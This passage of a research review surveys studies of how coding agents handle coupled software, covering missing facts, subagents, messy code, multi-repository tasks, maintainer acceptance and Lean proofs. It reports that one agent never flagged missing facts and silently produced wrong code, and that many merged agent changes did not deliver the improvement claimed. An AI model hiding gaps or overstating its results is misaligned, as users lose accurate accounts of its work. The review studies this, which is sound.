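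Agents often carried on without the facts they needed. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld all eight numbers, Claude Opus reported in all eight trials that it couldn't proceed. GPT-5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, never reported this and produced a wrong migration in all eight of its trials. A missing fact can therefore look like a reasoning mistake to someone who sees only the finished code.

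Models could also use a fact that appeared much earlier in the prompt. Mohammadi and colleagues gave models a required number, then up to 200,000 characters of irrelevant text, then the instruction to use the number. Models succeeded every time at every distance, and almost never when the number was missing. Because a 100% success rate can hide small effects, they also tried a version that required arithmetic on the number. One model's success rate fell to between 8% and 19%, but it still didn't decline with distance.

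This seems to conflict with Zhao's finding that longer lists in the prompt made the same steps harder. But Zhao's model had to find the right entries among many similar ones, while the irrelevant text here was easy to ignore. A small comparison by Mohammadi and colleagues suggests that the location of irrelevant material also matters. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, completed the Pydantic migration in two of three trials when the irrelevant material was in separate documents, but in only one of six when it was inside the files the agent had to edit. Codex completed it in three of three trials and two of six, respectively.

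### Following many rules at once

An appendix to the same study tests whether agents forget constraints during a long session. The agent read a document with sixteen rules for writing code, then got 24, 48 or 96 unrelated programming tasks, seeing each one only after it finished the last. A program checked every rule in every piece of code. In seven trials, the agent never broke a rule and never reread the document, although its context grew to about 140,000 tokens. It passed at least 2,688 checks in total. If the checks are independent, the chance of breaking a rule on any one of them was probably no more than about 0.1%.

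The experiment kept the number of rules at sixteen and varied the number of tasks, so sixteen isn't a measured limit. The program could also check each rule separately, and the agent didn't have to work out how a decision about one rule affected the rest; it only had to remember them all. The job therefore resembles the list of 48 fixes more than the migration.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that agents followed an instruction somewhat less often as a session went on. Each additional function an agent wrote was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following the instruction. At that rate, an agent that starts at 95% adherence would fall to about 86% after 20 functions. But the decline was uneven and appeared on only two of three tasks, and the researchers noticed it while inspecting data from a study of something else.

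Outside code, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found a much lower limit. Models' success at meeting every constraint in a request collapsed at five or six constraints, even when they could meet each one alone 70% to 85% of the time. As with the list of 48 fixes, success rates multiply, so a model that meets each of six independent constraints 80% of the time meets all six only 26% of the time. An apparent limit on the number of constraints may therefore reflect the model's reliability on single constraints, and the same model could seem to have a high limit with easy constraints and a low one with hard constraints.

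### Splitting coupled work between agents

A coding agent can delegate parts of a job to subagents, each of which has its own context. A subagent doesn't automatically know what the others have decided, so splitting a job should do more harm when its parts are coupled. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on the Pydantic migration and on twelve unrelated fixes in separate modules. The table shows how many trials succeeded:

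| Task | Agent | With subagents | One worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled migration | Codex | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Coupled migration | Claude Code | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Independent fixes | Codex | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Independent fixes | Claude Code | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Claude Code also finished the independent fixes 30% faster with subagents. The pattern fits the prediction, but Mohammadi and colleagues rightly call the test exploratory. If splitting the work made no difference to Codex, chance would produce a gap this large in favour of one worker about 12% of the time. The independent fixes were also easy enough that the agents completed them every time, so modest harm from splitting wouldn't have shown up.

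*CooperBench* (2026) gives stronger evidence that agents have trouble when they divide coupled work. Two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible but require changes to overlapping or interdependent code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a success rate of 25%, around 50% lower than when one agent wrote both features.

How work is divided among agents makes a large difference. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), a single agent passed 56.8% of the tests on a set of programming projects. Giving different files to different agents raised this only to 57.7% and cost 44% more, because the agents wrote conflicting interfaces and had to redo them. A system that kept closely related code together when dividing the work passed 68.1%, in a little over half the single agent's time. Splitting a job with interdependent parts can therefore help if few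 of the dependencies cross between agents.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked agents to build whole programs and scored them with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by only about one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. In longer runs on hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues looked at why programs stopped passing tests they had passed before. The most common cause was an edit to code that every input passes through, which made that code reject valid inputs that other features needed. Of the breaks the researchers could explain, such edits caused 15 of 22 in runs with subagents and 15 of 27 in runs with a single agent.

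In one run, the main agent was building a compiler for the programming language Solidity. It added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, although every line that imports another file has one. The agent then ran 27 tests, but all used one-line programs, so none revealed the problem. Coupling breaks were also common among single agents, so they can't all come from poor communication between agents. An agent can have access to all the code and still not consider what an edit will affect.

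Other failures did come from the split. In a single extra comparison, a main agent wrote the core of a Lua interpreter and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent provided it. The split version failed 76 tests that the single agent's version passed, 69 of them because of this missing access.

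On another task, building a tool that displays differences between files, the version with subagents finished 16 percentage points ahead of the single agent. The single agent had put nearly all its code in one file, while the subagents had written separate modules. How coupled a program is depends partly on how the agent builds it, so a score for a task's structure won't fully predict the structure the agent has to deal with.

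In *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found a similar condition on tasks from a range of fields. Subagents did better than a single context when the instructions for each subtask specified what information it needed and what it had to return. Without that specification, the single context did as well or better. As in MAKER, this reduces the coupling between agents to a short message. But Piriyakulkij and colleagues wrote the instructions using successful earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the subagents didn't have to discover a good way to divide the work.

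### The same task in messier code

Another approach is to keep the task the same and make the code around it worse. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compares six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair have the same behavior, architecture and dependencies, but one has much cleaner code. The messier versions contain, for example, duplicated logic, dead code and very long functions. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version, for a total of 660 trials.

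The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on cleaner code and 92.1% on messier code, so cleanliness made no detectable difference to success. But on cleaner code, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. The reductions were largest on tasks involving several modules, where it read 10.7% fewer tokens and returned to edited files about half as often. The reductions were also inconsistent. Among the non-control tasks, the agent read fewer tokens on cleaner code in 16 tasks and more in 11.

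Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, the tool they used to define cleanliness. The company has a commercial interest in showing that clean code matters to AI agents, and its employees also chose the repositories and wrote the tasks. The finding on success rates is more credible because it goes against that interest. The token savings favour the company's product, so someone outside the company needs to test them.

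The experiment is weak evidence about coupling because it varied how tangled the code was within each part but kept the architecture and the dependencies between parts the same. In one pair, the messier version had more than six times as much cognitive complexity per thousand lines, but the agent's test pass rate was only 1.3 percentage points lower.

If messy code slows people down, this result raises doubts about human time as a measure of difficulty. Suppose the messier versions take people twice as long. For an agent that succeeds 92% of the time on clean code, METR's curve with β = 1 would predict about 85% on messy code. The agent's test scores show no such drop, which would suggest that this kind of complexity hinders people more than it hinders agents. But Trivedi and Schmitt didn't time anyone, and the share of tests passed isn't the same as the share of tasks completed.

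Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, made larger changes to much smaller programs. Their system, GeneBench, rewrites a Python program with additions such as nested loops, parallel threads, functions in other files and calls to outside libraries. It keeps only versions that still pass the original tests. Across 13 models, success fell by an average of 35% relative to the original programs. These are the average success rates for each kind of question:

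| Question | Original program | Rewritten program |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the program's input | 56.7% | 49.6% |
| Predict the program's output | 57.2% | 46.2% |
| Fix a bug in a short function | 66.4% | 45.3% |
| Fix a bug in a class | 32.1% | 20.6% |
| Translate the program into Java | 43.5% | 21.7% |

For most of these questions, the study raises complexity while holding the task fixed. The correct input or output stays the same, and GeneBench puts the same bug in both versions. Translation is the exception, because the model has to translate all the added code, which makes the task itself larger. This may be why translation shows the largest relative fall.

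The rewritten programs are also 1.7 to 6.2 times as long in tokens, so the study doesn't separate complexity from length. Some of the added code has nothing to do with the answer, such as a statistical test whose result is ignored. Chen and colleagues argue that length isn't responsible, because the programs still fit easily into the models' contexts. This rules out a lack of space, but a longer program can also take more steps to follow or contain more distractions. Zhao's longer lists hurt performance well before the context was full. A fair control would add the same number of tokens in the form of simple code with no new branches or dependencies.

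The drop was smaller for the two models that reason before answering. After the rewriting, OpenAI's o4-mini predicted 96% of outputs correctly, down from 99%, although its success at fixing bugs in short functions fell from 96% to 73%. All the models are now old, and they answered single prompts and couldn't run the code, so the results may reveal little about current agents. But they show that success can fall even when the whole program is in the prompt.

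### Missing facts or too much structure

Missing facts are clearly enough to make an agent fail, but it is harder to show that they are the usual cause of failure on real software. Mohammadi and colleagues could not show this on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody can directly observe which facts an edit needs or which ones the model has, so they measured how many of the files linked to the edited file by imports the agent had read shortly before the edit, as a share of all such files. In 122 runs with usable records, this share distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

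One possible reason for the failure on SWE-bench is that it uses well-known open-source projects, so models may remember facts that they never read during the task. The score also measures dependencies badly. On tasks where Mohammadi and colleagues knew the true dependencies, the import links it uses captured only 40% of them, and 60% of those links were wrong. An agent that lacks a fact may also read more files while searching for it, which raises its score even though it knows less. The failure is therefore evidence against the score, but coherence debt itself remains untested on real projects.

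It also makes the account hard to refute, because if knowledge counts only when the model uses it, almost any mistake can be explained by a missing fact. For example, the agent that broke its compiler would count as not knowing that import lines end with a line break, even though it probably "knew" this from the thousands of Solidity programs that were almost certainly in its training data.

Mohammadi and colleagues also withdrew an earlier claim that their score could distinguish a lean repository from one padded with irrelevant text, while simple counts of the agent's activity could not. The result reversed when they ran 20 trials per condition. They now say that padding can't separate structure from effort, because it is designed to give the agent more to work through.

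Supplying the relevant code doesn't seem to be enough on real projects. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the code it had to edit for 70 SWE-bench Verified problems whose solutions change at least two files. The model solved 19 when it got the whole files and 25 when it got little more than the parts that needed changing. The difference may be noise, since two identical sets of runs disagreed on six problems. Most problems remained unsolved either way, but the model had only one attempt and couldn't run any tests, and some of the facts it needed may have been in other files.

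Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether a guide to the repository helps agents that can explore the code themselves. In 288 runs on 17 tasks, the guide made no detectable difference to success, though the study could have missed an effect of several percentage points. Most of the narrow failures Khatri examined came from errors of design or precision. In one, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, and the agent had the facts it needed about the repository but wrote code that retried after a failure.

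Facts can also contradict each other. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted the existing code, and the agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it required worse practice. In another experiment, agents with an outdated standard never chose the better practice, while agents with no standard chose it 33% of the time. Agents that had both the standard and the code had zero coherence debt, but they still had to decide which to trust.

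On balance, there is better evidence that agents are limited by which facts are available to them, but mainly because researchers have tested this more directly. None of these experiments varied the number or arrangement of links between parts of the code while giving the agent every fact and keeping the amount of code the same. The two explanations also overlap, because an agent usually has to find more facts before each edit when the task is more coupled.

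People have to find those facts too, which is part of why the migration takes them eight hours. If missing facts are the main limit, a list of the affected places and the decisions that link them should greatly improve an agent's chances. A similar list should help much less on an eight-hour task where people spend most of their time writing code. If the amount of structure is the main limit, the agent should often fail the migration even with the list.

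## How agent success varies with the structure of real software

In the experiments on code, researchers chose what to vary. Real software varies much more in structure, from single functions to changes that span several repositories, but other factors vary along with structure. A fix that touches five files usually has more lines and tests than a fix that touches one, and takes a person longer.

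### Complexity scores for single functions

Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, gave two models 300 short Python functions and asked what each function would return for a given input. They sorted the functions into three bands by cyclomatic complexity and depth of nesting. Both models did much worse on the more complex functions:

| Complexity | Functions | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | CodeLlama |
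|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 108 | 94% | 87% |
| Medium | 120 | 80% | 69% |
| High | 72 | 53% | 47% |

The models are old and had to answer without reasoning first. Also, all the functions in the high-complexity band came from LeetCode, a collection of programming puzzles, or from the hard part of the BigCodeBench benchmark, while none in the low-complexity band did. The gap between those two bands may therefore reflect the difference between simple exercises and difficult puzzles.

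Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues also fitted a regression with four metrics. It left out line count but included Halstead volume, which is a partial proxy for length. Two of the other metrics, cyclomatic complexity and the number of decision points, are nearly the same thing, so the regression could hardly separate their effects.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) trained a classifier to predict from a program's static properties, including its length, whether a model would understand it. The predictions were only modestly accurate, and the properties the classifier relied on most often were related to length. Models did somewhat worse on longer programs, and no other property stood out. The size confound that weakens these metrics as predictors of human maintenance seems to weaken them for AI too.

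Nesting may still matter for some tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe 400 Python programs in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely enough that a computer can check every state they can reach. Success fell with nested loops, complicated data structures and higher cyclomatic complexity, but the difficulty of the original programming problem didn't reliably predict it. However, Chen and colleagues grouped the programs by one property at a time, so each result may partly reflect length. A program with more loops also takes more work to describe, just as GeneBench's rewritten programs took more work to translate into Java.

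Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics*, used 53 metrics, including the number of lines, to score the code that models wrote rather than the code they read. Some of these metrics predicted whether the code was correct. But an answer's complexity can result from misunderstanding the task. In one example, GPT-4o had to list the even digits between two numbers but listed all the even numbers instead. Its code had a Halstead effort of 95, compared with 43 for the reference solution.

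Sepidband and colleagues then asked models to rewrite incorrect code so that it had different values for the five most predictive metrics. On one benchmark, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate by 36%, while feedback from running the code raised it by 12.5%. They didn't specify whether the values should be higher or lower, so the request may have worked simply by making the model try something else.

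### Files and lines edited

Scores for single functions can't measure coupling between files, so researchers often use the number of files in the reference solution as a rough measure of it. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a version of SWE-bench with a steady supply of new problems. Agents solved fewer than 10% of the problems whose fix edited at least three files or more than a hundred lines, and none whose fix edited seven or more files. These rates are from May 2025 and are far out of date.

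The paper attributes the drop to trouble coordinating edits across files, but success could drop steeply without any such trouble. Suppose an agent gets the edits to each file right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It would then succeed on 70% of one-file fixes, 34% of three-file fixes and 8% of seven-file fixes. The results would show that coupling between files matters only if success fell faster than this, or fell more for files that depend on one another than for independent files.

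SWE-bench Verified has few tasks that could show such a difference, because more than 80% of its fixes edit a single file. Agents don't have to read much of the code either. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88%. DeepSeek-V3.2 opened more files, but still no more than three in 56% of the tasks it solved. These figures cover only solved tasks, so they don't show whether agents failed the others because more files were relevant.

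SWE-bench Verified has the advantage of including estimates of human time, which came from a review by 93 software developers (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). The estimates rise with the size of the fix. Epoch AI found that fixes estimated to take under 15 minutes changed an average of 5 lines, those estimated to take 15 minutes to an hour changed 14, and longer ones changed 50.

Success also falls as the estimated time rises, but part of the fall comes from faulty tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for tests that are overspecified, meaning that they check details the task description never asked for. An agent can fail such a test with a perfectly good solution. The study flagged 13% of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 25% of those in the middle band and 58% of those estimated at over an hour. These are the average success rates of the 30 best public submissions,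 with the rate for all tasks calculated from the other two:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | All tasks | Flagged tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 86% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 72% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 38% | 16% | 68% |

Across all tasks, success falls by 48 percentage points from the shortest band to the longest, but without the flagged tasks it falls by only 25 points. The effect of the tests is uncertain because some of the flagged tasks may also be harder for other reasons, and only 19 unflagged tasks are in the longest band. The same problem probably affects comparisons by file count, since a larger change gives test writers more choices of name, format and layout to check, and an agent can't guess them all.

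None of these analyses compares one-file fixes with multi-file fixes in the same time band. Researchers could do so with public data, and the comparison would come close to holding human time constant while structure varies. If a fifth of the 261 tasks in the middle band edit several files, those roughly 50 tasks would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about 15 percentage points, but not a gap of 5 points. The band also covers a fourfold range of times, and the multi-file fixes are probably concentrated near the top, so they would still take longer on average than the one-file fixes.

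Success also falls with repository size. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents have to find the bugs as well as fix them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved 4.7% of the bugs. The best rate for any model was 13.4% in repositories with fewer than 100,000 lines of code and 1.2% in those with more than 500,000. Larger repositories have more dependencies and more places to search, so either could explain the drop.

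Another possible reason is that agents stop after a few fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 14.9% of the bugs in repositories with fewer than 25 known bugs and 2.2% in those with at least 75. At those rates, it would fix about three bugs in a repository with 20 and about two in one with 100. An agent that always fixes two or three bugs and then stops would have a much lower rate in repositories with more bugs, even if every bug were equally easy to fix.

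### Tasks that span several repositories

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real tasks that require changes in two or three repositories. Half are bug fixes and half are new features. In 80% of the tasks, one repository provides something that another uses, such as an interface or a data format. In the rest, several repositories have to implement the same behaviour. An agent solves a task only if every repository that needed changes passes all its tests. The reference solutions change a median of 13 files and 416 lines, including tests and documentation.

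The best of seven agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 42.5% of the tasks. It solved 46 of the 107 tasks with two repositories (43%) and 5 of the 13 with three (38%). With one more success on the three-repository tasks, its rate there would have been the higher of the two. All seven agents did worse on the three-repository tasks, which is better evidence of a real difference. But task type may explain some of that difference, because all 13 three-repository tasks are features, while more than half of the two-repository tasks are bug fixes, and six of the seven agents did worse on features than on bug fixes.

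Wang and colleagues suggest that coordination may become harder with more repositories, but the drop in success they found is smaller than it would be if Codex's results in different repositories were independent. Codex got 63% of individual repositories right in the two-repository tasks and 67% in the three-repository tasks. With independent results, it would have solved 40% and 30% of the tasks, and it solved more than that in both cases. This doesn't rule out trouble with coordination. Some tasks are easier than others in all their repositories, which raises the chance of getting every repository right and could hide the harm from coupling.

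Codex failed 69 tasks. In 41, it edited every repository that needed changes but got something wrong. In 26, it missed a necessary change, and in the other two it identified a necessary change but didn't make it. One task required the same policy in three versions of a library, written in Go, Python and Ruby. Codex treated the task as being about the Go version, completed that one correctly and left the other two unchanged.

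In another task, one program had to send information about an error to a second program as a structured record. Codex made both programs use a plain string instead, and its own tests used strings too. A measure of how consistent the parts of the code were with one another would not have detected this failure, because every part shared the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether working on one repository at a time helps. For 89 of the tasks, they ran Codex once with all the repositories available, then separately on each repository that needed changes, with the same instructions. The table shows how many tasks it solved:

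| | Tasks | Together | Separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 29 | 10 | 13 |
| Features | 60 | 26 | 19 |
| All | 89 | 36 | 32 |

This pattern is plausible because fixing a bug in one repository may require little knowledge of the other, while adding a feature often requires both to be consistent on something that doesn't exist yet. However, if working separately made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time for features and about 38% of the time for bug fixes. Wang and colleagues also left out 31 tasks, all bug fixes, because the instructions would have needed rewriting.

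Most of the repositories that Codex got right only when it worked on them separately were ones it had not edited in the joint run. Of the 73 repositories that failed in the joint run, Codex had left 20 untouched, and it got 12 of these right in separate runs. It had edited the other 53 and got only 5 of those right in separate runs. The separate runs also used about three times as many requests to the model, so the comparison favoured them.

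Missing facts explain some of the harm from working separately. In one task, a reporting tool had to collect information from a service in another repository. When Codex had access to both, it read the service's code and used the correct table and field names. When it had only the reporting tool, it looked for the service's code, couldn't find it and used the wrong names. In coherence-debt terms, splitting the work left the agent's context without facts it needed for the edit.

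Success also depends on factors other than task structure. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42.5% of the tasks in Codex but only 32.5% in Claude Code, a larger difference than the one between tasks spanning two and three repositories. Wang and colleagues also had to revise the tests that came with the original changes for 88 of the 120 tasks, nearly always because the tests required particular names, file locations or wording. Using the original tests would probably have made coordination look much harder than it is.

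### How maintainers respond to wide changes

Outside benchmarks, the people who maintain a project decide whether to accept an agent's work. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes that six coding agents proposed to make software faster or less wasteful. Maintainers merged 57% of the 1,105 changes they had decided on. They merged 62% of those that touched at most one production file, 57% of those that touched two and 51% of those that touched three or more.

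Changes that touched at least two production files were also larger, with a median of 148 changed lines of production code, compared with 30 for the rest. Codex kept 57% of its changes to a single production file, while GitHub Copilot and Devin did so in 35% to 38% of theirs. Maintainers merged 73% of Codex's changes, 50% of Copilot's and 30% of Devin's. The person who runs Codex usually merges its work as well, so who reviewed the changes may explain part of the lower merge rate for changes that touched more files.

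File counts can mislead in another way, because some of the extra files contain generated code or unrelated edits. Qi and colleagues therefore read each change and identified the ones in which several files had to change together for one purpose. Maintainers accepted 53% of these connected changes and 60% of the others. The difference depended heavily on the type of project:

| Type of project | Connected changes | Other changes |
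|---|---|---|
| Content | 68% | 70% |
| Libraries | 67% | 69% |
| Server and client software | 78% | 59% |
| Programming languages | 40% | 58% |
| Big-data systems | 38% | 54% |
| Build tools | 26% | 52% |

Structural complexity could explain this if compilers, data systems and build tools are more tightly coupled, so that changing several files is more likely to break something. But maintainers of these projects accept fewer changes overall and may simply be more cautious. More than half of the decisions in the programming-language group come from one repository, and each type has only 50 to 143 decisions.

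A project's record of merging agents' proposals was a far better predictor of acceptance than the width of the change. Maintainers accepted 33% of changes in projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier proposals from agents, and 84% in projects that had merged more than 90%. Whether the change was connected made no detectable difference in a regression that also included the agent, the size of the change and the project's history.

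The study also includes a comparison similar to the one between the two eight-hour jobs. Some of the connected changes altered an interface and everything that used it, as in the migration. Others repeated the same improvement in several places, which is more like the list of fixes. The two kinds were similar in size, with a median of 114 lines in three files for the interface changes and 92 lines in four files for the repeated improvements. Acceptance ranged only from 47% to 59% across all the kinds of connected change that Qi and colleagues identified, and the differences could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against a large effect of coupling, though the study could have missed a gap of ten points.

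Acceptance doesn't measure correctness, which is the main reason for caution. When Qi and colleagues ran 30 of the merged changes, only 18 delivered the claimed improvement, and 14 altered the software's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of rejections. Some of the reasons they did give concerned the design of the whole system. In one project, Copilot proposed a caching service that changed five production files, and the maintainer closed the proposal within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had caching built in.

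### Building on earlier changes

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench start every task from code that the project's developers wrote, but an agent that maintains a program for months has to build on its own earlier changes. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this makes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python repositories and turned each change into a task. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from their own.

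The design holds the request, the agent and the tests constant, so only the starting code differs. Across ten combinations of agent and model, the average success rate was 4.0 percentage points lower on the second task and 7.2 points lower on the third when agents started from their own code. On the first task, both versions start from identical code, so the 1.8-point difference in the other direction gives an idea of how much results vary between runs.

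The loss was larger when agents also had to leave the tests for all the earlier tasks passing. The table shows how often they met this stricter standard, depending on whether their own starting code already failed some of the earlier tests:

| State of the agent's own code | Pairs of runs | From developers' code | From the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
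| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Total | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Most of the loss therefore comes from mistakes that agents inherit and don't repair. This is partly true by definition, because the tests for those mistakes keep failing. But inherited mistakes also made the new task harder. Where earlier tests already failed, agents' success rate on new tasks was 7.6 percentage points lower, counting only the tests for the new task. Where all earlier tests passed, there was no clear difference. Pan and colleagues conclude that the agents' code is harder to build on only if it is already wrong.

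In one case, an agent had to let a program read a list of code changes from a string. The agent's code split the string into lines and dropped the line endings, which the program needed. The next task was to accept strings in another part of the program. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it found its earlier method and copied it, which made the two parts consistent but repeated the error, so it failed again.

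In another case, later success depended on how an agent arranged the code. The agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, which had dropped a function that the program used. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole file, which worked like the one written rule in the migration, but the agent rewrote only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Developers later added code that relied on the shared definition, and on the third task the version built on the agent's change failed 8 of 10 tests in code unrelated to the request.

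The agents couldn't see the tests they had failed, and they started each task in a new session with no memory of the last. A real team would usually run its old tests after every change and catch some of these mistakes. Some tests also require the names the developers happened to choose. When Pan and colleagues counted only cases where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, the agents' success rate on the new tasks was still 4.4 points lower.

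The tasks provide little evidence about highly coupled software, because the median repository has only 1,744 lines of Python and the median reference solution changes 17 lines in one file. Pan and colleagues checked whether earlier changes that affected more dependent parts of the program made the next task harder. They found no clear association, but the check included only 36 cases in which the agent's own code seemed to have caused a failure. It would also be useful to compare the 145 later tasks that extend, modify or depend on earlier behaviour with the 55 that don't. If coupling between tasks causes the loss, the loss should be much smaller for the unrelated tasks.

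The result complicates the use of human time as a measure of difficulty, because time estimates normally assume a fixed starting point. A request that is easy in sound code can be hard in code with a hidden mistake. The mistake would probably slow a person down too, so measuring human time again in the flawed code might capture some of the difference. But an agent's success over a month of work would still depend on how many of its early mistakes go unfixed, which its success rate on separate tasks doesn't measure.

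### Very large formal proofs

The largest coupled projects that agents have completed are mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human-written proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages.

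These proofs are long and deep. The final theorem depends on many earlier results, which depend on others, and a single false step would invalidate the proof. If each additional dependency raised the chance of failure as much as it does in ordinary software, agents would have been very unlikely to finish either project.

Lean makes such dependencies much easier to manage. Suppose theorem A relies on lemma B. One agent can prove A using only the exact statement of B while another agent works on proving B. Any valid proof of B will do, because A doesn't depend on how B is proved. If the second agent proves something slightly different, Lean immediately rejects the combination. Each statement works like the short messages between MAKER's agents.

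Ordinary software rarely has interfaces this exact. A compiler can check that two programs both use a string, but it can't detect that the task required a structured record. Tests check only the cases that someone thought of, and the agents in Pan and colleagues' study couldn't see them. In Lean, an agent that breaks an earlier result finds out as soon as it runs the checker, so mistakes in proofs don't pass unnoticed from one agent to the next.

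Some coupling remains because many results can depend on one definition, and changing it can invalidate their proofs all at once. The checker also can't verify that a definition expresses what mathematicians meant by it. Someone has to choose definitions and intermediate statements that fit together, and mathematicians had already done much of this for both theorems in their published proofs. The work on the classification exposed errors in the published arguments, but most were minor.

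Neither project gives a time horizon in METR's sense, because the agents could keep trying until the checker accepted a proof. Two completed projects also can't show how often similar attempts fail. They do show that agents can complete an enormous project with many dependencies, at least when its parts are connected by statements that a computer can check.
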